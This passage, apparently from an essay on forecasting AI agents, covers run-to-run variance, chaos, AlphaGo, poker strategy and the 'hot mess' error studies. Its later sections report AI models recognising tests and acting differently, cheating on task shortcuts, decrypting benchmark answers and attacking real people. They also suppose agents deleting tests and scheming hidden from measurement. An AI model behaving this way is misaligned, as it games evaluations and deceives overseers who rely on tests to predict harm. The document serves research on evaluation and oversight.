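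Despite such cases, a forecaster who knows how an agent did on a task before can often predict how it will do again. The best agent in the study, Devstral-2, solved 63.5% of tasks on an average attempt. If every attempt at every task had independently had that same chance of success, the agent would have solved about 10% of tasks in all five attempts. It actually solved 49.1% in all five and 76.2% in at least one, so all five attempts had the same result on about 73% of tasks.

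In some settings, the details matter less than the overall plan. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that, across 1,140 runs, agents that called software tools in several steps reliably picked the same tools in the same order. They varied mainly in the details they passed to the tools, and this variation had no significant effect on success. Consistency also varies widely between models. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), runs of a Llama model had diverged by the second step on about half the tasks, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5.

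Operating a computer seems harder to do consistently. The GPT-5 agent that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. They also ran three open models at temperature zero, with software whose arithmetic gave the same result for every batch size, and the agents still succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. The screens and programs an agent works with can also vary slightly from run to run. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the screen, the share of tasks that Claude solved in all three attempts fell from 61% to 56%.

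An early mistake can also stay hidden for a long time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 coding runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. Serious failures can be rare enough that a typical run doesn't show them. In *AgentPerturb* (2026), disturbing an agent's inputs hardly changed the length of a typical run, but a few runs got stuck in something like a loop. For some disturbances, these few runs nearly doubled the average amount of text the agent had to process. Someone planning a budget would need to know about them as well as the typical run.

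### Is this really chaos?

Researchers often describe these results as chaos or a butterfly effect. The strongest case for using the word "chaos" literally comes from some newer methods that feed a weighted average of the possible tokens back into the model, instead of one chosen token. This average can vary continuously, like air pressure. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) studied a simplified version of this loop in models with up to 72 billion parameters. At some settings the loop settled into repeating text, and at others it had a positive Lyapunov exponent and never settled. Changing only the batch layout made 190 of 192 chaotic loops in the smallest model drift apart, while 182 of 192 repeating loops stayed together.

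Jones says that ordinary text generation is a different system. As the temperature approaches zero, the loop in the study can take only finitely many values, so it must eventually repeat. Rounding also had far less effect on ordinary reasoning at temperature zero, where changing the batch size altered only 2.3% of a model's answers to school mathematics problems.

Jaca, Török and Benedek argue in *Chaos in reason* (2026) that ordinary generation shows signs of chaos. They slightly changed the numbers that represent a prompt inside a small reasoning model and compared the outputs at temperature zero. In about 90% of pairs, both runs produced the same tokens for a while, and the difference between their internal numbers sometimes shrank. Then one token differed and the runs separated abruptly. They concede that they could not robustly estimate the Lyapunov exponent because tokens are discrete.

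Lorenz's errors grew steadily, but differences inside a language model usually have no visible effect until they tip a near-tie between possible next words. Islam and colleagues found a similar pattern at a finer scale. Most of the tiniest changes to a model's input had no effect on its internal result, but a few caused sudden jumps.

A simple model shows why this matters for forecasting. If rounding has one chance in 1,000 of changing any given token, two runs will agree on all of a 100-token answer about 90% of the time, but on all of a 10,000-token chain of reasoning less than once in 20,000 attempts. Switching from the usual 16-bit number format, BF16, to the 32-bit format FP32 makes rounding errors about 65,000 times smaller. In a chaotic system whose errors double at each step, that reduction would delay divergence by only 16 steps. But if the chance of changing a token shrinks in proportion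 to the error, two FP32 runs will agree on the whole 10,000-token chain more than 99.9% of the time. Yuan and colleagues found much the same in practice, as the 9-point variation in the reasoning model's scores disappeared with FP32.

The evidence from agents is also mixed. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) compares one model's beliefs about a task when it was run in different software. In one comparison, the disagreement was 0.40 after one step, 0.49 after eight and 0.48 after twenty. It did not grow exponentially, but it was already so large after one step that it may have had little room to grow.

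The word "chaos" is literally correct for some loops that feed continuous values back into a model. For ordinary text generation it is an analogy, useful because a trivial early difference can lead to a completely different result, but misleading about how much better precision would help. A chaotic computation can still be repeated exactly, and Lorenz would have got his first results again if he had typed in all the digits. Being able to run an exact copy gives a model's owner an advantage over a weather forecaster.

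### Why neither chaos nor dice make an agent

Chaotic and random systems can look the same from outside. Motter and Campbell explain that the present state of a random system allows more than one next state, while that of a chaotic system allows only one. A forecaster without exact measurements may still arrive at the same list of probabilities for both.

Neither unpredictability nor randomness gives a system agency. A storm's path may be impossible to forecast a month ahead, but the storm has no goals and no picture of the world, so it does not choose to turn north. If an engineer made a thermostat ignore the temperature whenever two dice showed a double six, the thermostat would be harder to predict and worse at controlling the heating, but it would have no more agency. The random element Turing proposed for computers would not give them agency either.

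Kane, who thinks free choices need real indeterminism, has suggested that chaos in the brain might magnify tiny quantum events until they affect a decision. Even then, the indeterminism would come from the quantum events, and chaos would only amplify it.

The Feynman experiment shows that a surprising output may have little to do with an agent's choices. The batch size helped determine whether the model wrote "Queens" or "New York City", and batch size had nothing to do with any goal the model might have had. In the Django case, a goal does explain why both runs looked for the code they had to change and tried to change it. Someone who knew the task could have predicted this, but not which run would search the whole folder.

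## AlphaGo's move 37: foreseeing the result but not the move

In the Django example, it was a matter of chance which run searched the whole folder and succeeded. A forecast can also fail because the system is better at its task than the forecaster. The best-known case comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory.

In March 2016, Lee Sedol, a Go professional with 18 world titles, played five games in Seoul against AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played at O10. Michael Redmond, a professional player commentating live, said "I don't really know if it's a good or bad move", according to Kill Screen's *Just what are we losing to Google's AlphaGo*. AlphaGo won the game, and Lee said afterwards that he had never felt he was ahead.

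Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo five months earlier, explains on Google Arts & Culture that this figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations. The estimate was about human players, not how likely AlphaGo was to play the move, though Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* says more loosely that the move had this chance "of being used". With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points were free, so a blind guess had about a 1 in 325 chance of being right. A forecast based on how people play would have given the move about a thirtieth of that chance.

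AlphaGo could rate a move as very unlikely for a human and still play it because it combined two neural networks with a search. One network, which first learned from thousands of expert games, suggested moves. The other estimated who would win from a given position. The search looked ahead along many lines of play and spent more time on moves that seemed to lead to wins. According to a University of Toronto interview, human-like preferences guided this search at first, but AlphaGo could override them when it found something better. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have scored very highly to overcome such a low starting probability. The search also sampled some lines at random, so the same trained program might have chosen differently on another run.

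Lee had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities, but after seeing move 37 he said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Perhaps it was, but its search explains the move without free will. A player strong enough to find the move would also have been less surprised by it.

### Why a weaker player cannot name every move

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about something like the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers cannot extrapolate past the point where their characters become smarter than the writers themselves.

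Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, turned this into an argument about prediction. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* sets it out using Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997:

1. Suppose a spectator could always name Deep Blue's next move.
2. In a game of their own, the spectator could ask what Deep Blue would play in each position, and play that.
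3. The spectator would then play as well as Deep Blue.
4. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot always name its next move.

The word "always" matters because a beginner can often predict that a strong player will take back a piece. Someone with a second copy of Deep Blue could name every move, barring small differences in timing, but they could then play as well as Deep Blue by relaying those moves. The argument also fails for very simple games. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no program can play it better than someone who has.

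Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win and was good at winning. This is an example of Vingean uncertainty, in which someone cannot predict a more skilled agent's next action but is confident of the result it will reach. Predicting the result uses Dennett's intentional stance, because it relies on the agent's goal and competence. Roman Yampolskiy's argument that people cannot predict a smarter AI is also about its specific actions, so it allows for predictions of the result.

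An imaginary program called RandomBlue shows that confidence in Deep Blue winning doesn't come from predicting its moves. Suppose a spectator gives a probability to each move Deep Blue might make. If there are 20 legal moves and the spectator has no idea which is best, they can give each one 5% and still be calibrated. RandomBlue picks its move at random according to these probabilities. The spectator's forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both programs, but they should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly.

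When Deep Blue plays a move that its opponent thought unlikely, the opponent should expect to lose sooner, because Deep Blue's search has probably found something they missed. But when RandomBlue plays the same move, the opponent should expect to win sooner, because the move was chosen at random and is probably bad.

### How safe the bet on the winner is

The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, puts a number on this confidence. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game is

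E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. A player rated 400 points higher has an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. That could mean winning 91% of games and losing the rest, or winning 82% and drawing 18%. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so an 800-point gap gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

| Rating gap | Expected score per game | Chance of winning at least three games of five |
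|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 200 | 0.76 | 91% |
| 400 | 0.91 | 99.3% |
| 800 | 0.99 | 99.999% |

The last column assumes no draws and independent games. A spectator who cannot predict the stronger player's next move can still be fairly sure who will win the game, and even more sure who will win the match.

But ratings come from past results, and AlphaGo had no record against players of Lee's strength. Lee recalls in Google's *8 years later* that he expected an easy victory, and AlphaGo's 4–1 win surprised DeepMind too. AlphaGo's victory was therefore uncertain before the first game. It became more likely with each game AlphaGo won, though its moves became no easier to predict.

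### What the bet depends on

This kind of forecast is reliable when the forecaster knows the agent's goal, the agent acts in a bounded setting, and the agent has a record of skill at similar tasks.

The rules of Go and chess define winning and determine which moves are legal. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015) describes a novice playing against a powerful chess program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. An AI agent with a web browser and a command line has no such set of legal moves. If it is told to make some code pass its tests, it might fix the code, delete the tests or ask somebody else for help. Someone could correctly predict that the tests would pass and still be unhappy with the result.

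Goals are also harder to know outside games. A developer can write an instruction, but training may have taught the model to pursue something slightly different, such as approval from whoever reads its answer. Arbital argues that some forecasts are still possible when the goal is unknown. Someone who found a well-designed alien machine could guess that its superconducting cables were meant to carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, an AI with almost any large project would have a use for money and computers. Yudkowsky calls this instrumental convergence. It lets people forecast what an agent will try to acquire, but not how the agent will use it.

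AI developers can check the record of skill more easily than the other conditions, since coding agents tend to succeed again on tasks they have solved before. But a good record covers only the situations that produced it. AlphaGo won the first three games, but those wins did not show how it would handle the position in the fourth after Lee played his own 1 in 10,000 move, the 78th. In *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, Garlock (2016) reports that Redmond studied the game and became convinced that this move "didn't actually work". AlphaGo nevertheless answered it with a mistake that lost it the game, and the next day its makers were still trying to understand why.

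The conditions hold quite well for an AI searching for a mathematical proof that a computer can check. The goal is clear, the checker accepts or rejects the proof, and earlier problems provide a record. None of the conditions holds well for an AI running a company for a year, because people may disagree about what counts as success and no comparable record exists. Superior skill may make such an AI's actions harder to foresee without making the result easier to foresee.

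### Does more reasoning make AI less predictable?

At NeurIPS, an AI conference, Ilya Sutskever predicted in December 2024 that reasoning would make AI less predictable, saying, "The more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes." Reuters illustrates the claim with move 37 and quotes him as saying that the really good chess programs are unpredictable to the best human players. He contrasted reasoning systems with ordinary deep learning, which he called "very predictable". *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*, published by Computing, compares ordinary deep learning to human intuition.

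AlphaGo has a network that learned from expert games, which works something like intuition, and a search, which works something like reasoning. The network gave move 37 one chance in 10,000, but the search led AlphaGo to play it. In this case, more reasoning did make the program less predictable to people.

Reasoning can also make answers easier to predict. People who guess the product of 17 and 24 give many different answers, while people who work it out nearly all say 408. A careful reasoner is easy to predict when a question has one right answer and the predictor can find it too. Sutskever's claim is most plausible when the system's reasoning goes further than the predictor's.

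It can also mean three different things:

- Surprising good moves: the system reaches its goal by a route that the predictor would not have found.
- Inconsistent answers: the system gives different answers to the same question, and some of them are wrong.
- Unforeseen goals: the system competently pursues something that its makers did not intend.

Sutskever's chess example is about moves that are good but surprising. He also predicted that future systems "will not get confused", so he was hardly forecasting inconsistent answers. But someone who hears that reasoning makes AI unpredictable could easily expect inconsistent answers too, and researchers have tested whether they are associated with longer reasoning.

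### Measuring inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided models' errors into two parts. Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average:

Error = Bias² + Variance

A bathroom scale that always shows 3 kg too much has an average squared error of 9, all of it bias. A scale that shows 3 kg too much half the time and 3 kg too little the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it is variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second. For a set of questions, they add up the variance on every question and divide by the total error.

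They wanted to know whether a very capable AI that fails will look more like the first scale or the second. A model with a wrong goal should keep making the same mistake, while a model that is a "hot mess" should make a different one each time.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's open Qwen3 family. These models were current in the summer of 2025, and today's best are far more capable. The tasks were two multiple-choice tests (GPQA, on graduate-level science, and MMLU, on general knowledge), 500 real software problems, and questions about safety, such as how the model would react to being disconnected. Each model answered each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 attempts used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three answers per set. Some of the measured variance therefore comes from changes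 in the prompt, and the measure mixes what Rabanser and colleagues call consistency and robustness.

| What changed | What happened to error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Questions on which the model reasoned or acted for longer | Rose for every frontier model and task |
| Longer attempts compared with shorter ones at the same question | Rose sharply, with little change in accuracy |
| Larger models, easy questions | Fell |
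| Larger models, hardest questions | Mostly rose, but noisily |
| A larger reasoning budget | Fell slightly, except for Sonnet 4 |
| Averaging over several answers | Fell |

A reasoning budget is a setting that controls how much a model may reason before it answers. Models that happened to reason for longer than usual on a question made less consistent errors, but models with a larger budget mostly made slightly more consistent ones. One possible explanation for this apparent contradiction is that uncertainty between two answers makes a model both reason for longer and answer less consistently. Hägele and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but suggest that larger budgets may help models notice and correct mistakes.

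To test averaging, they collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, and bias did not change. If a model starts with a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.4, its error-incoherence is 0.8. Averaging eight answers cuts the variance to 0.05, so total error falls from 0.5 to 0.15 and error-incoherence falls to about 0.33.

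The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers think this suggests that the models learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to take long sequences of steps reliably.

Their blog post concludes that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like AIs steadily pursuing goals they were not trained to have. In its example, an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

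### Objections to the "hot mess" reading

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that most of the experiments did not show larger models becoming less coherent, and argued that the measure has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an error-incoherence of almost 1 even though it is hardly ever wrong, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

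Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, apologised for sloppy passages in the blog post and revised it to make clear that the measure describes only the make-up of a model's errors. But he defended the paper. He agreed that the broken model counts as coherent, but said the nearly perfect model would be much better to have, because any wrong goal it pursued would not stay the same across copies or over time. He considers the link between longer tasks and less consistent errors extremely robust, and the effect of model size complicated.

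RobertM also complained that the paper leaves out models that scheme against their developers. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such scheming would show up as bias, since the model would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want. But a model that behaved well whenever researchers were measuring it would show no such bias.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a problem with the measure itself that is easy to see on a question with two options. Suppose a model chooses the right option with probability p. In the squared-error version of the measure, which Hägele and colleagues also used, the error is 2(1 − p), the squared bias is 2(1 − p)² and the variance is 2p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error gives p, so error-incoherence on a single question of this kind equals the model's accuracy.

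| Share of answers that are right | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The model that is right 90% of the time and the model that is wrong 90% of the time give their usual answers equally often, but the first scores nine times higher on error-incoherence. The paper's main version of the measure, which uses logarithms, exaggerates this effect. When Graham and colleagues ran the published code on invented answers to a three-option question, a model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.000, and one that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125.

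A larger model can therefore score as more incoherent just because it is right more often. Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the original data for the hardest fifth of MMLU with four other measures of inconsistency, such as how often two answers to the same question disagree. All four fell from the smallest to the largest model in each of three families. This seems to refute the claim that larger models are less consistent on hard questions, at least for these models and tests. The finding about length is harder to explain by accuracy, which hardly differed between longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

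*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for that finding. A short argument may support only one or two of a question's options, while a long one can make a plausible case for more. If so, longer attempts would spread over more answers because of how the questions are written, regardless of the model. The experiments do not rule this out.

Graham and colleagues also ran their own test, using 175 clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They chose these because, they argue, even a perfectly coherent model may vary its answers when a question is ambiguous or when it has no preference. They asked each model each question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Sixteen ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged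 1.06 positions per question, while a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4. When asked 20 times who it was, that version gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time.

This is good evidence that current models rarely contradict themselves on clear, short questions. It is weaker evidence about long reasoning, because the researchers turned reasoning off or kept it low in the models that offered it. Together, the experiments give little support to the idea that reasoning itself makes a model's answers erratic, but they do suggest that a model's mistakes on long tasks are less likely to recur.

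### Responding to an error and to a good surprise

If a model makes different mistakes on different attempts, its users can ask several times and take the most common answer, or have it check its work before going on. Asking repeatedly is easy for a multiple-choice question, but an agent cannot repeat an action like sending an email and average the results. The remedy also depends on why the mistakes happen. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes a model that has lost track of something it read earlier from one that never looked for the information it needed. Repeating the lost information just before the decision should help the first, and prompting the model to ask questions should help the second. The post proposes testing this on the paper's failures, but does not report doing so.

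Repetition and averaging could do harm when the surprising answer is right. If DeepMind had blocked every move that fewer than one human in 1,000 would play, AlphaGo could not have played move 37. Pushing a system toward the usual answer makes it easier to predict by removing the skill that people wanted from it. It is better to check the result in a way that doesn't depend on having expected it, such as running a program's tests or checking each step of a proof.

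People often can't tell from a single surprising action which response is right. Redmond, an expert, could not say whether move 37 was good. Suppose an agent that buys stock for a shop usually orders about 40 umbrellas a month, but one day drafts an order for 4,000. Before the order goes out, the manager can run the agent several more times on a copy of the same records. If the new runs produce orders for 38, 41 and 40, the large order was probably a stray error, and using the median of several runs would have prevented it.

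If every run orders about 4,000 umbrellas, the agent may be stocking up because the only supplier is about to close. Or it may be ordering in bulk to get a discount, because its developers rewarded it for paying low prices per item. Running the agent again can't show which explanation is right, since a clever plan and a badly chosen goal can both produce the same order every time. The manager has to find out whether the supplier is closing and whether the shop could sell that many umbrellas.

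Hägele and colleagues expect badly chosen training goals to cause a larger share of errors as models improve, because better models will vary less and come closer to doing what their training rewarded. If the developers did reward the shop's agent for low prices per item, a more capable version would more reliably order too many umbrellas, and averaging its answers would not help.

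## Poker programs and models that recognise tests

Strategic opacity is unpredictability that an agent produces or maintains because it would be worse off if others predicted it correctly. Good penalty takers in football, for example, vary their shots so that the goalkeeper doesn't know which corner to dive for. The shop's agent has no such reason to be unpredictable, because it loses nothing if its manager can predict how many umbrellas it will order.

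### A matching game

Suppose two players each secretly choose heads or tails. One of them, the matcher, earns 2 points if both chose heads and 1 point if both chose tails. The opponent earns 1 point if the choices differ.

| | Opponent plays heads | Opponent plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher plays heads | Matcher 2, opponent 0 | Matcher 0, opponent 1 |
| Matcher plays tails | Matcher 0, opponent 1 | Matcher 1, opponent 0 |

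No pair of fixed choices is stable. If both players always chose heads, the opponent would do better to switch to tails. The matcher would then switch to tails too, the opponent would go back to heads, and so on. Play can be stable only if both use mixed strategies, choosing at random with fixed odds.

Let q be the probability that the opponent plays heads:

1. Heads earns the matcher 2q points on average, and tails earns 1 − q.
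2. If heads earned more, the matcher would always play heads, and the opponent could win every round with tails.
3. If tails earned more, the matcher would always play tails, and the opponent could win every round with heads.
4. The odds are therefore stable only if 2q = 1 − q, which gives q = 1/3.

So the opponent plays heads one time in three. If the matcher plays heads with probability p, the opponent earns an average of 1 − p by playing heads and p by playing tails. These are equal when p is one half, so the matcher plays heads half the time. Neither player can then gain by changing strategy alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The matcher averages 2/3 of a point per round and the opponent 1/2.

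The matcher can know the opponent's odds exactly and still not know the next play. The best guess is tails, which is right two times in three, and each play has 0.92 bits of uncertainty out of a possible 1. Knowing the odds doesn't help the matcher earn more, because heads and tails both average 2/3 of a point. A matcher who could foresee every play would average 4/3 and the opponent would earn nothing, so being unpredictable earns the opponent half a point per round.

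### Pluribus

Poker players have the same reason to mix their play. Suppose the pot holds $100, and on the last round a player bets another $100 with either a very strong hand or a worthless one. The opponent's hand beats only the worthless one. Calling wins $200 against a bluff and loses $100 otherwise. If b is the share of bets that are bluffs, calling breaks even when 200b = 100(1 − b), which again gives b = 1/3. Opponents learn to fold against someone who never bluffs and to call against someone who bluffs too often.

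In 2019, Noam Brown of Facebook and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University described Pluribus, a program for six-player Texas hold'em, in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, starting with random moves. It compared what it had won with what other actions would have won, and made the better actions more likely. This produced a set of probabilities for folding, calling and raising in each kind of situation.

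During a match, Pluribus improved on these probabilities by looking a few moves ahead. It worked out how it would play every hand it could be holding before choosing an action for its real cards. If it had planned only for its real hand, its bets could have revealed that hand to opponents.

In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a group of 13 who had each won over $1 million at poker. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes. With a big blind of $100, Pluribus would have won about $4.80 a hand. If Pluribus had been no better than the professionals, luck would have produced a result this good about 3% of the time. In a second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of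 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

Elias said the program's main strength was its use of mixed strategies. He explained that people try to do the same, but most can't randomise so consistently. Aaronson's key-guessing program exploited the same weakness.

### Randomising, hiding and deceiving

A penalty taker can make a shot hard to predict in several ways:

- Randomising: the player picks a corner by chance, with odds the goalkeeper may know.
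- Hiding information: the player has already chosen a corner and gives no sign of which.
- Deceiving: the player looks at the left corner and shoots to the right.

Randomising and hiding leave a careful forecaster unsure, but deception makes the forecaster confident and wrong. In the matching game, a forecaster who knows that the opponent plays heads a third of the time gets an average Brier score of 0.22, where lower is better. One who knows nothing about the odds and always says 50% gets 0.25. If the opponent tricks the forecaster into giving heads a 90% chance every time, the score rises to 0.54.

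Bluffing is a borderline case of deception, because a bluff need not give anyone a false belief. Opponents can know how often the poker program Pluribus bluffs and still be unsure whether a particular bet is a bluff.

### When a model recognises a test

AI developers predict how a model will behave in use largely from how it behaves in tests. A model may identify its situation as a test, correctly or not. This is called evaluation awareness, and it can undermine these predictions.

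Suppose a model does something harmful in a share a of runs when it suspects a test, and in a share b when it doesn't. Let r be the share of test runs in which it suspects a test, and s the share of real runs in which it does. Then

Harm rate in tests = r·a + (1 − r)·b

Harm rate in use = s·a + (1 − s)·b

Subtracting the first from the second gives a gap of (r − s)(b − a).

| Suspects a test (in tests / in use) | Harm rate (suspicious / not) | Harm rate in tests | Harm rate in use |
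|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 0% | 0% / 5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 90% / 90% | 0% / 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 90% / 0% | 5% / 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 90% / 0% | 10% / 5% | 9.5% | 5% |

In the first row, the model is ten times as harmful in use as in tests. More tests wouldn't reveal this, because they would only measure the 0.5% more precisely. In the last row, the model behaves worse when it suspects a test, so tests make it look more dangerous than it is.

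The gap disappears if the model suspects a test equally often in tests and in use, or if its suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour. Testers can work towards the first condition by making tests more realistic, for example by building them from real usage, as *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* proposes. Developers can work towards the second through training. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema, a writer on the forum LessWrong, calls this second condition evaluation invariance and notes that Anthropic asks for it in the constitution for its Claude models.

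It is hard to check whether either approach has worked. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that even indirect measures of awareness, such as what a model writes in its reasoning, need data from real use to validate them.

### How often models suspect a test

The simplest measure is how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Four models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where they had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Another model played the user and made up the results of the assistants' tools. When the assistants reasoned before answering, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 17.1% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3%. The researchers found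 no sabotage, but warned that a model might attempt it only when confident that nobody would notice.

They also showed models pairs of transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test. When both showed ordinary coding work, with the real transcripts taken from UK AISI staff, the best model was right only 62% of the time and most did worse than chance. But every model could tell the sabotage scenarios from real work more often than not. The simulated surroundings had become convincing, but the tasks still looked like tests. That may be unavoidable for high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to AI. Souly and colleagues note that this matters less if the same tasks come up in real use, because models would be just as suspicious of them there.

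By December 2026, the figures were much higher. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it pursues the goals its developers intend. Anthropic says the model's frequent suspicion makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost nothing to near American levels within months.

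The 96% does not mean that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in 96% of cases, or even that it concluded it was in a test. Anthropic's own measure is stricter. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal calculations, and counted a transcript only if they could connect awareness of a test to a real choice the model made. As cheema reports, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts from Anthropic's automated tests met this standard, compared with 36% of Opus 5.5's. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how large the change in behaviour was, or whether it was for the better. In terms of the formula, Anthropic has published estimates related to r, but not to b − a.

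Counting how often models say they suspect a test can also miss many cases where they recognise one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers called probes on the internal numbers of six open models. Given a random test prompt and a random prompt from a real conversation, the probe at each model's best layer scored the test prompt higher more than 70% of the time. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test showed no sign of suspicion, and the probe's score hardly predicted which answers would. However, a probe can detect that a prompt looks like a test question even if the model has concluded nothing from it. The test prompts included school mathematics problems, which look unlike most conversations.

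Some testers already distrust their results when a model is aware of being tested. Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder, because the model had so often recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison 2025). According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator later declined to give a verdict on another leading model for the same reason. Recognition can spoil tests of ability too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where a model worked out which web-search test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

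### Changing what a model believes

The simplest experiment for measuring b − a is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a single task tested over a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. But *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values bias their answers, also reports that a note saying the prompt was part of an evaluation reduced the bias in almost all the models that got it.

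OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results if the explanation was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose.

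The presumed purpose of a test also affected how Google's Gemini behaved. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* quotes Google DeepMind researchers who found that recognising an artificial scenario did not reliably improve the model's behaviour. Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted a scenario as a puzzle or a hacking contest. Someone correcting a forecast for evaluation awareness therefore can't assume that a model always behaves better in tests than in real use.

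Researchers can also intervene inside the model. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed internal features that had grown stronger during alignment training. When they suppressed one linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. This suggests that awareness of being tested was preventing some bad behaviour. The result isn't conclusive, because suppressing a sense that something is fake may affect more than the model's beliefs about tests. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 shows more awareness than previous models, but with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

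A model that says it suspects a test may not be acting on that suspicion. UK AISI studied this by replaying a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had targeted real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Newer models attacked less in such replays, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports disagreement over whether this is because they were better trained or because they recognised that they were being tested.

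### Strategy or a learned response

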